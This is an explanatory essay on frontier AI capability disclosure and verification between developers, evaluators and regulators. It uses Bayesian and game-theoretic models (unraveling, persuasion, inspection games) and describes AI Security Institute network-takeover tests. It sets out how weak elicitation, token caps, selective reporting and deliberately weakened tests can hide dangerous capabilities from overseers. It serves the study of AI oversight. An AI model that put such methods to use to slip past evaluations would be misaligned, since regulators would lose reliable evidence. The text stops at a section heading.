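# Disclosing and verifying what frontier AI models can do when developers and regulators believe different things

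## What is disclosed, what is verified, and why the parties disagree

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test them for abilities that could do serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks. Everyone else learns about those abilities from what the companies choose or are required to report, and from a fairly small number of outside tests. Decisions to release, restrict or regulate a model depend on this evidence, and the people who read it often reach different conclusions.

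The developer is the company that trains the model and holds the first-hand evidence about it. An evaluator is an outside body, private or public, that tests the model or checks the developer's claims, and an auditor is an evaluator that checks against a standard. A regulator is a public authority that can impose duties on the developer. These parties sometimes disagree because one is deceiving another, which means deliberately creating or maintaining the other's mistaken belief. They may also disagree because one holds a mistaken belief (a misperception) that nobody deliberately caused. An audit designed to catch lies may do little about an honest error that the auditor shares.

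### Who can observe what

The developer has the most evidence about what its model can do. It has the training records, the unreleased versions, variants without the usual safety refusals, the logs of its own tests and the staff who ran them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists these and many other sources that a company could open to an auditor, including board minutes and approval emails. Even so, the developer's knowledge has gaps. The paper, which argues for a profession of independent AI auditors, points out that companies have a limited ability to foresee the outside risks of their systems, and that release deadlines press safety teams to narrow their questions.

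An evaluator's access agreement determines what it can see. Usually the evaluator can send queries to the model and read the answers but cannot inspect the model's internals, an arrangement called black-box access. Evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days to test the Astra model before its public release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, independent work often needs at least 20 business days.

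The regulator mostly receives reports, incident notices and briefings, some of them required by law. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, and share test results, incidents and near misses more widely, with independent experts and other developers that also report. They wanted to reduce what they called an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government. Developers probably lack information on some points too, since a government may know more than they do about who would misuse a model and with what resources.

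Developers have the best evidence about what their models can do, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable reading of it. Outsiders are easier to believe, but they often lack the access they need to assess risk, as Brundage and colleagues note.

### An example: can the model take over a network?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models but does not regulate them. It tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could break into a simulated corporate network and take control of it without human steering. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged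 16.

A capability is what a model can do when someone directs and equips it to do so. This is separate from its propensity, which is whether it would do the same thing unasked. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in a company's policy or in law, at which stricter safeguards or duties begin. AISI concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On this evidence, the model would cross a threshold set at attacking weakly defended networks, but the parties would still disagree about whether it crosses one set at attacking well-defended networks.

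Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, computing time and further training. Company policies tie it to their thresholds. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commits the company to in-depth tests with "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" whenever preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability. The assessment gave that policy half marks on this point because the company offered no evidence that its elicitation effort would match a real attacker's.

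Disclosure is the developer's release of evidence about its model to a regulator, an evaluator or the public. Verification is a check of the developer's claim by someone who doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. Together they produce assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, but that assurance can be much narrower than it looks. If a developer discloses that its model scored 3 out of 10 on a test and an evaluator repeats the test with the same result, the evaluator has verified the score, but it is still as uncertain as before whether the model could take over a bank.

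Assurance also varies in degree, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception as well as error. They say the upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Three sources of disagreement

A developer and a regulator may disagree because they have seen different evidence. The developer may have watched an unreleased version finish the simulated attack while the regulator has read only a summary. This is the easiest disagreement to resolve, at least in principle, because sharing the evidence removes it. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows a theorem of Robert Aumann's about two people with a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in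 what they have observed. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows, and so on), the two numbers must be equal. So a developer and a regulator who keep disagreeing after a frank exchange of estimates must have some other reason, perhaps that one of them doubts the exchange was frank.

The parties disagree partly because they have different priors, the probabilities they assign to claims before seeing the evidence. An engineer who has watched many models fail outside the laboratory and an official who has seen several reassuring forecasts prove wrong will start with different beliefs, and they will still disagree after reading the same report.

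The parties can agree on every test result and still disagree about what it implies outside the test. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests against defenders who can detect and counter an attack, which cost more and are harder to run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that benchmarks overstate ability when their tasks resemble the training data, and understate it when a refusal or a broken website stops a model from finishing a task it could otherwise complete. Without agreement on whether a score is too high or too low, one party can discount it and another can adjust it upward, both in good faith.

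### One result, different conclusions

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Let *H* be the claim that the model can take over a well-defended network unaided, and *E* the observation that it took over an undefended one in a test. Then

odds of *H* after the test = odds of *H* before × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false).

In an invented example, a developer gives *H* a prior of 10 percent and a regulator gives it 50 percent. Both think that a model with the ability would pass the test 90 percent of the time, and that a model without it would pass 30 percent of the time. A pass therefore triples each party's odds on *H*. The developer's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 percent, and the regulator's go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent. Both interpret the result in the same way and raise their estimates, but the gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 50.

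An evaluator might also start at 50 percent but think that a test on an undefended network gives no evidence about a defended one. This evaluator expects a model without the ability to pass as often as a model with it, 90 percent of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the result leaves the estimate at 50 percent.

| Party | Prior | Pass rate if able | Pass rate if not able | After one pass | After five passes |
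|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% | 96% |
| Regulator | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 99.6% |
| Evaluator | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The last column assumes five independent tests of the same kind, which is optimistic because repeated runs of one test share its flaws. More evidence nearly closes the gap between the developer and the regulator, who differed only in their priors, but widens the gap between the regulator and the evaluator, who began in agreement. Evidence about the link, such as a test on a network with defenders, would help narrow that second gap.

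In the table, each party is certain of its own pass rates. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask what happens when two Bayesians with different priors are slightly unsure how signals relate to the truth. They prove that a vanishingly small amount of this doubt can keep the two substantially apart forever, even with unlimited shared evidence, which standard theory predicts would bring them together. In one of their examples, inspectors look for a secret nuclear programme. Radioactive residue at three sites looks like proof, but residue everywhere in the country suggests that the instruments are wrong, so at some point more positive readings stop being evidence for a programme. The result holds when large errors are unlikely but not extremely so (distributions with thick tails), and fails when they are vanishingly rare,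 as under a normal distribution. They also show that beliefs can come close for a long time and later diverge, so a period of agreement between developer and regulator does not guarantee that they will continue to agree.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A model that passes a test without outside help has shown that it can do the task. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, turn this into a formula. They place dangerous ability on a single scale and treat the highest level that any test detects as a lower bound on the true level. If the true level *y* lies above a threshold *y\**, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

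exp( −∫ *r*(*u*) d*u* ), with the integral running from *y\** to *y*,

where *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. The chance of a miss is large when the tests are insensitive or when the model has only just crossed the line, which is exactly when a warning would be most useful.

Put numbers in. With a constant sensitivity of 2 and a model half a unit over the line, the tests miss it 37 percent of the time. A regulator who starts at 50 percent and sees a failed test should then come down only to about 27 percent. Triple the sensitivity, and the same failure brings the figure to about 5 percent. (The model assumes no false alarms, which leaked or over-familiar test questions would spoil.)

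A test's ability to detect a capability depends heavily on how many tokens the tester allows, tokens being the units of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have recorded only failures. In an extreme case from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same model scored 0.08 percent on a mathematics benchmark when testers cut off its answers after eight tokens, and 93.18 percent when they allowed 1,024. A limit of a few million tokens on a long task has the same effect but is harder to notice. Results also depend on supporting software. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 fifteenth of 18 models at unaided intrusion, but the model rivalled the leader once the firm gave it a program that connects a model to hacking tools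 and keeps it on task. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* notes that the firm was launching a defensive product at the time, so the finding deserves some caution.

A failed test still gives some evidence of a model's limits. That evidence is stronger if the score stops rising as the budget grows, and on a medical benchmark AISI found that every model levelled off within the usual budget. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a plateau can come from time limits or caps on the number of turns, and that giving all models the same set-up does not guarantee full elicitation for any of them. The paper also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. The earlier version had failed the second network, which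 models industrial control systems, and AISI had cautioned at the time that it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. Because the model had changed, one cannot tell how much of the earlier failure was due to inadequate elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

### The game theory needed, and what "stable" means

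A developer that reports that its model failed a test may know that the test was underfunded, or may believe the result. How much testing it pays for depends on what it expects others to check, so the situation is a game. The players are the parties whose choices affect the outcome. A strategy is a complete plan of action, such as "test at full budget and publish whatever comes out". A payoff is a number measuring how good an outcome is for a player, taking into account testing costs, delay, penalties and harm. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone.

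Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. If a regulator always checks, the developer tests thoroughly and the checks become unnecessary. But once the regulator stops checking, the developer may test less thoroughly, which makes checking worthwhile again. Equilibrium then requires a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among actions with set probabilities, as a tax office does when it audits a random share of returns.

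Most of this theory assumes a common prior, so the parties' beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. This assumption suits the study of concealment better than the study of honest misperception. Hypergames drop the assumption of a shared view altogether and let each party have its own belief about which game is being played.

An arrangement for disclosure and verification is stable when each party believes it would gain nothing by leaving and observes nothing that contradicts the beliefs it relies on. The second condition comes from self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces to Battigalli in 1987 and to Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player makes a best reply to beliefs that may be false but that feedback from actual play cannot refute. *Self-confirming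 Games* (2017) stresses that the concept leaves open what players believe about situations that never arise.

A regulator may accept cheap tests because it thinks expensive ones would show nothing more. If the developer agrees, it runs the cheap tests and reports that the model failed them. Every report fits their shared belief, so nobody orders the test that could refute it. This can go on for years, with a dangerous capability unnoticed, even though nobody lies. Formenti proves, for a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players distrust their own models of the situation, that more informative feedback shrinks the set of outcomes that can persist in this way. An occasional test with a very large budget would provide such feedback. In *Self-confirming Games*, a steady state also requires that players discover nothing new as they play, so an arrangement can break down even while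 every party keeps to it, because one of them has discovered a possibility it had not conceived of.

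## Theory of disclosure: when silence reveals and when it hides

A developer usually chooses which of its test results to show a regulator. If a report is incomplete or never arrives, the regulator has to guess what is missing. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly for sellers and buyers or companies and investors. Their best-known result is that, under strict conditions, hiding bad news does not work, because the other side assumes the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. But a regulator's mistaken beliefs can make this result fail even if no one lies.

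### Why silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He may be vague but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because he would have said seven if it held seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for what he calls games of persuasion. His examples include a regulated firm that selects the data its regulator sees.

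A seller wants to look good, but a developer facing a regulator wants its model to look less dangerous. Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be at any of five levels, 1 to 5. The developer knows the level and can prove it at no cost. The regulator imposes a burden equal to the level it infers, or to the average of the levels that remain possible if there are several. The developer wants the smallest possible burden.

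1. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would infer the average, 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 would get a lighter burden by proving their level, so they disclose.
2. That leaves levels 3, 4 and 5 silent, with an average of 4. A developer at level 3 would rather bear 3 than 4, so it discloses too.
3. Levels 4 and 5 remain, with an average of 4.5, and level 4 discloses.
4. Silence can now come only from level 5, so the regulator infers 5. A developer at that level bears the same burden whether it speaks or not.

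Economists call this process unraveling. The regulator ends up knowing every developer's level without having demanded a single report.

Grossman's unraveling argument assumes that disclosure is free, truthful and easy to check afterwards. Milgrom points out that his version also lets the listener verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so detect any withholding. Both require that every sender wants to push the listener's beliefs in the same direction. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) drops this condition, which makes partial disclosure and complete silence possible outcomes. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that unraveling is often incomplete in practice.

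Milgrom also considers a listener who can absorb only a few items of a longer list. In equilibrium, the sender reports its most favourable items, and the listener assumes each missing item is no better than the worst one reported. A regulator reading a ten-line summary of several hundred test results is in this position, and it does fairly well if it knows how long the full list is.

### A developer that may have nothing to show

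A silent developer may have no evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One of his answers, worked through in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news, and the manager with no news cannot prove it.

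Let the developer in the example have evidence with probability 1/2. Levels 1, 2 and 3 disclose when they can, and levels 4 and 5 stay silent. A silent developer then belongs to one of two groups. With probability 0.5 it has no evidence, and its level averages 3. With probability 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.2 it has evidence of level 4 or 5, which average 4.5. The regulator therefore infers

(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5) / (0.5 + 0.2) = 2.4 / 0.7 ≈ 3.43.

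A developer that can prove it is at level 3 discloses, because it prefers a burden of 3 to the 3.43 it would bear if silent. A developer at level 4 stays silent, because it prefers 3.43 to 4, so nobody wants to switch. Developers without evidence bear 3.43 even though their level averages 3, because the regulator can't tell them apart from the higher-level developers that choose silence.

The regulator has the right prior and knows which capability levels hide. Smith cites a result that in equilibrium the regulator reads silence as harshly as any pattern of hiding could justify. In the example, the average level behind silence would be lower than in equilibrium if only level 5 hid (3.33) or if levels 3, 4 and 5 all hid (3.375). The regulator's average estimate is right, but it cannot tell which silent developers have a dangerous model.

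Silence becomes more informative as evidence becomes more common. If developers have evidence 90 percent of the time, only those at level 5 hide it, and the regulator infers a level of about 4.29 from silence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states more generally that silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed. So a regulator benefits from learning that a test took place even if it never learns the result. This is an argument for having developers report the existence of tests and training runs, as Kolt and colleagues proposed for training runs.

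### A regulator that has ruled out the worst

Now suppose the regulator is convinced that levels 4 and 5 do not exist yet. It thinks levels 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and the developer knows the regulator believes this. In fact, all five levels are still equally likely, and the developer still has evidence half the time.

From the regulator's point of view, a developer without evidence has an average level of 2, and the only one with a reason to hide is a developer at level 3, which it expects with probability 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6. It infers

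(0.5 × 2 + 1/6 × 3) / (0.5 + 1/6) = 1.5 / 0.667 = 2.25.

At that price, levels 3, 4 and 5 all prefer silence. The true average behind silence is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 2.7 / 0.8 = 3.375.

The regulator underestimates the silent developers by more than a full level. Developers at level 3, who disclosed when the regulator had the right prior, now also stay silent. The average burden across all developers falls from 3 to 2.1.

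| Developer has evidence | Regulator's belief | Levels that disclose | Regulator infers from silence | True average behind silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | All levels possible | 1 to 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Half the time | All levels possible | 1 to 3 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Half the time | Rules out 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 2.25 | 3.375 |
| Half the time | Rules out 1 and 2 | 1 to 4 | 4.25 | 3.33 |

The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which the regulator overestimates capabilities. Such a regulator gets more disclosure, because silence has such bad consequences for developers that even one at level 4 discloses, but it overburdens developers that truly have nothing to disclose. This row, like the rest of the example, assumes that proof convinces a regulator even of a level it had ruled out.

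An underestimating regulator is unlikely to discover its error. The developers who could correct it, those at levels 4 and 5, are silent. No developer at any level loses from the error, so none has a reason to point it out. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) proves a more general version of this, in which every type of sender gains when the listener's prior shifts in the sender's favour. The only visible sign is that developers are silent in 80 percent of cases, when the regulator expects 67 percent. Among ten models, that is eight silent developers instead of six or seven, a difference nobody would notice. This is the self-confirming pattern described earlier, except that here one side knows the regulator's belief is wrong.

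The developer can benefit from the regulator's mistaken prior without knowing that it is mistaken. If the developer wrongly supposes that the regulator has the right prior, it discloses level 3 and hides only levels 4 and 5, expecting the regulator to infer 3.43 from silence. The regulator still infers 2.25. The developer withheld evidence, but it did not set out to exploit the regulator's mistake and may be surprised by how low the estimate is.

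Rising capabilities alone need not reduce disclosure. Smith shows that in Dye's model, with normally distributed values, the chance of disclosure does not depend on the average value, as long as both sides know that average. So if models become more dangerous, developers disclose as often as before when the regulator's expectations keep up, but less often when those expectations lag behind.

### Costs and regulatory tiers

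Disclosure can take up a developer's staff time, cause delay or reveal trade secrets. Verrecchia (1983) added a fixed disclosure cost, known to everyone, to a model in which the sender always has evidence. Senders then disclose only if their news is good enough to justify the cost. The main finding is that the news has to be better when the cost is higher (summarised in Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

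In the five-level example with every developer informed, a disclosure cost of 1.25 produces two equilibria. If the regulator expects developers at levels 4 and 5 to hide, it infers 4.5 from silence, and a developer at level 3 does better by disclosing, since 3 + 1.25 = 4.25 is less than 4.5. If the regulator expects developers at level 3 to hide as well, it infers 4, and they do better by hiding. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the parties have come to expect, so two countries with identical rules could see different amounts of disclosure. At a cost of 2 or more, there is an equilibrium in which nobody discloses.

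*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats Dye's and Verrecchia's explanations as cases of a single model, in which the sender privately knows its cost of disclosure. A cost that is randomly either zero or infinite gives Dye's model, and a fixed cost gives Verrecchia's. The paper also shows that costs do not always produce silence, contrary to a common belief. If very bad outcomes are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), the listener infers something so bad from silence that senders disclose despite the cost. A regulator might get this effect if it takes extreme capabilities seriously, but not if it has ruled them out.

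Regulation often comes in tiers, which gives developers another reason to stay quiet. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a listener with a finite number of actions and finds that unraveling can fail even when disclosure is free. Suppose the regulator has two regimes and applies the strict one only if it infers a level above 3.5. If everyone stays silent, it infers 3 and applies the light regime to all. A developer at level 1 already gets the best regime available, so it has no reason to come forward, and a developer at level 5 goes unnoticed. Unraveling depends on the safest developers wanting to distinguish themselves, and a capability threshold removes that motive for any developer that expects to be below it anyway.

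### Claims that nobody can prove

It is difficult for a developer to prove that it looked hard and found nothing. If the developer in the example could only make claims without proof, it would claim level 1 whatever the truth, so the regulator would ignore the claim and infer level 3.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that talk can carry some information even when the sender can say anything without penalty, provided the two sides' interests partly coincide. In their model, both sides share a prior, and the sender wants an action that differs from the listener's preferred one by a fixed amount. Suppose danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the regulator wants a burden equal to the danger, and the developer wants one that is lower by 0.1. The developer can then credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator imposes 0.85 or 0.35, the middle of each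 range, and a developer at exactly 0.7, which wants a burden of 0.6, is indifferent between them. If the developer wants a burden lower by 0.25 or more, nothing it says is credible. In the 0.1 example, an alarming statement is more precise than a reassuring one because it narrows the danger to a range of 0.3 instead of 0.7.

Grossman suggests that a seller who cannot prove a car is well built can instead guarantee it against breakdown, which anyone can observe. Buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty. He assumes that buyers dislike risk and that the chance of a breakdown depends only on quality. A developer could similarly accept liability for specified incidents. The analogy is loose because harm from a model also depends on who attacks whom, and some harms would exceed what any company could pay.

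### Choosing the test, or not testing

A developer can also influence the regulator by choosing which test to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed this choice in a model called Bayesian persuasion. The sender and the listener start from the same prior. The sender picks a test before knowing the truth and commits to publishing the result, and the listener knows exactly how the test works, so the sender neither hides nor misreports anything.

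Suppose that both sides think a model is dangerous with probability 40 percent, and that the regulator allows release only if that figure is 20 percent or less. Without a test, it blocks the release. With a perfectly accurate test, the model comes out clean 60 percent of the time. The developer can do better with a weaker test, one that always clears a safe model and also clears a dangerous one 37.5 percent of the time. It comes out clean with probability

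0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75,

and 0.15 / 0.75 = 20 percent of the cleared models are dangerous, which the regulator just tolerates. The regulator understands all of this and still allows release 75 percent of the time. In a real evaluation, a developer could weaken a test in this way by limiting elicitation. Requiring publication of every result would not help, since the developer already publishes every result.

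A regulator that doesn't know how weak the test is will overestimate what a clean result shows. If the developer can run several tests and publish only one, the commitment no longer holds, and the regulator must again guess what is missing.

Whether a developer wants to test at all depends on the reporting rules. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a sender who learns in secret, so that the listener sees neither the test nor its result. If disclosure is also voluntary, testing is attractive. In the five-level example with a correct regulator, a developer without evidence bears a burden of 3.43. If it tests secretly, it can disclose levels 1 to 3 and hide the rest, which lowers its average burden by 0.86, to (1 + 2 + 3 + 3.43 + 3.43) / 5 ≈ 2.57. With the regulator that has ruled out levels 4 and 5, the gain is only 0.30, because the burden of staying silent is already low. A test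 that itself added a burden of 0.5 would therefore be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

If the developer must report any result it has but does not have to test, a regulator with correct beliefs infers 3 when there are no results. Testing would also lead to an average burden of 3, so the developer has no reason to test if testing costs anything. A regulator that underestimates infers 2 when there are no results. The developer should still expect a burden of 3 if it tests, so not testing lowers its expected burden by one unit, even if the test is free. A duty to report can therefore reduce the available evidence unless it comes with a duty to test. Deterring violations of either duty requires audits, and how often to audit is a separate problem.

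### When the parties start from different priors

So far the developer has wanted a low burden regardless of the truth. A developer that wants the regulator to get the right answer can behave similarly just because the two disagree.

Return to the earlier example of the network takeover, with the developer at 10 percent, the regulator at 50, and the same pass rates of 90 and 30 percent. A completed test attack takes the regulator to 75 percent, and a failed one to 12.5. The regulator gives a completed attack a 60 percent chance, so on average it expects to stay at 50. The developer gives it only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36 percent, and so expects the regulator to end up at

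0.36 × 75 + 0.64 × 12.5 = 35 percent.

The regulator expects the test to move the developer from 10 percent to about 16. Each side expects the evidence to bring the other closer to its own view. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that this is roughly true in general, and that a more informative test strengthens the effect. Two parties that sincerely disagree can therefore both be eager for an informative test, though one of them will probably be disappointed by the result.

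Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study how this disagreement affects the choice of test. In one example, a drug company chooses which animal tests to run before the US Food and Drug Administration decides on human trials. They assume that each side knows the other's prior and that both agree on how the test behaves. They find that the sender, such as the drug company, can gain from a test even where it would gain nothing under a shared prior. The calculation above is a simple case. If the developer's burden were proportional to the regulator's estimate, no test could be expected to lower it under a shared prior, but with differing priors the developer expects it to fall from 50 to 35.

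Disagreement also changes how tempting a weak test is. In the release example, suppose the regulator still sees a 40 percent chance that the model is dangerous, but the developer sees only a 10 percent chance. The developer expects an accurate test to clear the model 90 percent of the time and the weak test to clear it 93.75 percent of the time. It gains less than 4 percentage points from the weak test, compared with 15 when it shared the regulator's prior. A developer that privately puts the chance of danger at 80 percent would gain 30 points. So a developer confident that its model is safe has little reason to resist a rigorous test, unless the test is costly or slow. Resisting a cheap, fast and rigorous test is some evidence that the developer privately doubts the model is safe.

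In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model an adviser who has to work to find evidence and can withhold it. The adviser and the decision maker want the same thing and differ only in their priors. The more their priors differ, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, but the less of it the adviser reveals.

The network example shows why even an honest adviser might withhold evidence. Suppose that the developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as close as possible to its own, and that it has a test result half the time. If it sees the model complete the attack, its own estimate rises to 25 percent. Publishing the result would raise the regulator's estimate to 75 percent, which the developer considers a serious overreaction. If the developer stays silent, the regulator allows for the chance that it is hiding something and arrives at about 59 percent. That is closer to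 25, so the developer stays silent. If the model had failed, the developer would have published the result. An outsider would see the developer publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones, as a dishonest company would, even though this developer sincerely believes it is preventing a mistake.

Che and Kartik identify two motives for gathering evidence, and the developer here has both. The first is persuasion: the developer expects evidence to win the regulator over. The second is avoiding prejudice, the suspicion that falls on silence. Without a result, the developer faces a regulator whose belief is at 59 percent instead of 50. Because of these incentives, a decision maker who can choose among many advisers does best with one who disagrees to some extent. A regulator might therefore prefer an evaluator whose outlook differs from its own, provided it can check what the evaluator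 leaves out. This conclusion depends on the adviser and the decision maker sharing the same aims, so it fits an independent evaluator better than a developer with a product to sell.

### Two audiences

Developers sometimes want to look capable, because investors and customers pay for capability. The same test result can therefore raise both a company's share price and its regulatory burden. Iraq may have faced a similar conflict before 2003, because it wanted to deter its neighbours but also needed to satisfy weapons inspectors.

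Farrell and Gibbons (1989) compared private and public statements to two audiences. They assumed that claims can't be proved, that making them doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff, and that this payoff is the sum of what the speaker gets from each audience. Suppose that a developer's model is either strong or weak, and that regulation lowers the developer's payoff by 3 if the regulator believes the model is strong. Investors' belief that the model is strong is worth 4 to a developer that really has a strong model, because it can put the money to use, and 2 to one that doesn't. In private, both kinds of developer tell investors that their model is strong and tell the regulator that it is weak, so neither audience learns anything. In a single public statement, both kinds tell the truth, because claiming a strong model gains the developer that has one 4 − 3 = 1 but would give the other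 2 − 3 = −1.

A public statement deters companies from both exaggerating and understating a model's abilities when the cost of regulation lies between the two gains, here between 2 and 4. At a cost of 1, every company would boast, and at a cost of 5, every company would play its model down. Both audiences must also receive the same statement, because a confidential briefing that contradicts it would remove the deterrent, and they must care about the same ability. Skill at finding software flaws meets this last condition because it attracts customers and worries regulators. But a company can praise its model's coding in public and play down its knowledge of biology without contradicting itself.

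Public disclosure can also make reports less honest. A developer that wants rules suited to its model may be honest with the regulator in private, but may be tempted to exaggerate when investors can see the report too. This is an argument for some confidential reporting.

Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) studied a company whose financing terms are visible to both investors and a competitor. They found that, in the equilibria they consider reasonable, the company reveals its private information through those terms if this raises its expected profits in the product market, and conceals it otherwise. By analogy, a developer's disclosures may depend more on what customers, competitors and regulators will do than on what investors want to know.

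When a company can prove what it discloses, its decision to disclose depends largely on whether the unfriendly audience has already made up its mind. Smith describes a model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990) in which a company wants to impress investors without attracting a new competitor. If the market is already optimistic, the competitor will probably enter anyway, so the company discloses everything. If the market is pessimistic, good news could persuade the competitor to enter, so the company may stay silent. By the same reasoning, an AI developer facing a regulator that is considering strict rules will disclose its evidence if the regulator already expects strong models, but is more likely to stay silent if the regulator doubts that models are strong.

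### When being able to reveal makes a party worse off

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) shows that an informed and well-meaning adviser can harm the party it serves. In its example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker does not know which. The attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI adviser that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and wants the defender to do well will prove it when the defender is strong. The attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence to mean weakness and responds with a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

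This is another case of unraveling, but with a hostile listener. The defender would be better off if the adviser could commit to saying nothing, but a promise of silence is not credible once the adviser knows that the defender is strong. The proof assumes that the attacker and defender share a prior and that their interests are not completely opposed. Companies that can prove how well they protect their models from theft could create the same problem, since thieves would learn to target companies that offer no proof.

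## Theory of inspection: how often to audit and what an audit must catch

A duty to report every test result has little effect if a developer can leave out the worrying ones and nobody checks. But checks take up staff and time on both sides, so a regulator will not want to audit every report on every model. Game theorists have studied this trade-off since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods leaving a military assembly line or tremors that could be nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in arms control, insurance accounting and environmental surveillance. Inspection games differ from ordinary statistics because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

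### The inspection game in one matrix

Suppose a developer has tested its model and owes the regulator the results. The developer can send a full report or a summary that looks complete but omits the worrying results. The regulator can trust the document or audit it, and must choose without knowing which kind it has received. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the regulator's.

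| | Regulator trusts | Regulator audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Full report** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Misleading summary** | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

Auditing a full report lowers each side's payoff by 1. If the developer submits a summary and the regulator doesn't audit it, the developer gets 1 more than it would for a full report, and the regulator gets 0. If the regulator audits the summary, the developer's payoff falls to 1, and the regulator gets 2 because it still obtains the full results.

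No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because in every cell of the table one side would do better by switching. In the mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

Let *f* be the probability that the developer submits a full report, and let *a* be the probability that the regulator audits. The regulator's payoff is 2 if it audits, whatever the developer does, and 3*f* if it trusts the document. These are equal when *f* = 2/3. The developer's payoff is 3 − *a* for a full report and 4 − 3*a* for a summary, which are equal when *a* = 1/2. In equilibrium, the developer submits a full report two-thirds of the time and the regulator audits half the time, giving the developer a payoff of 2.5 and the regulator 2. A third of documents are misleading and half of those escape an audit, so the regulator is wrong about one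 document in six.

### The paradox of penalties

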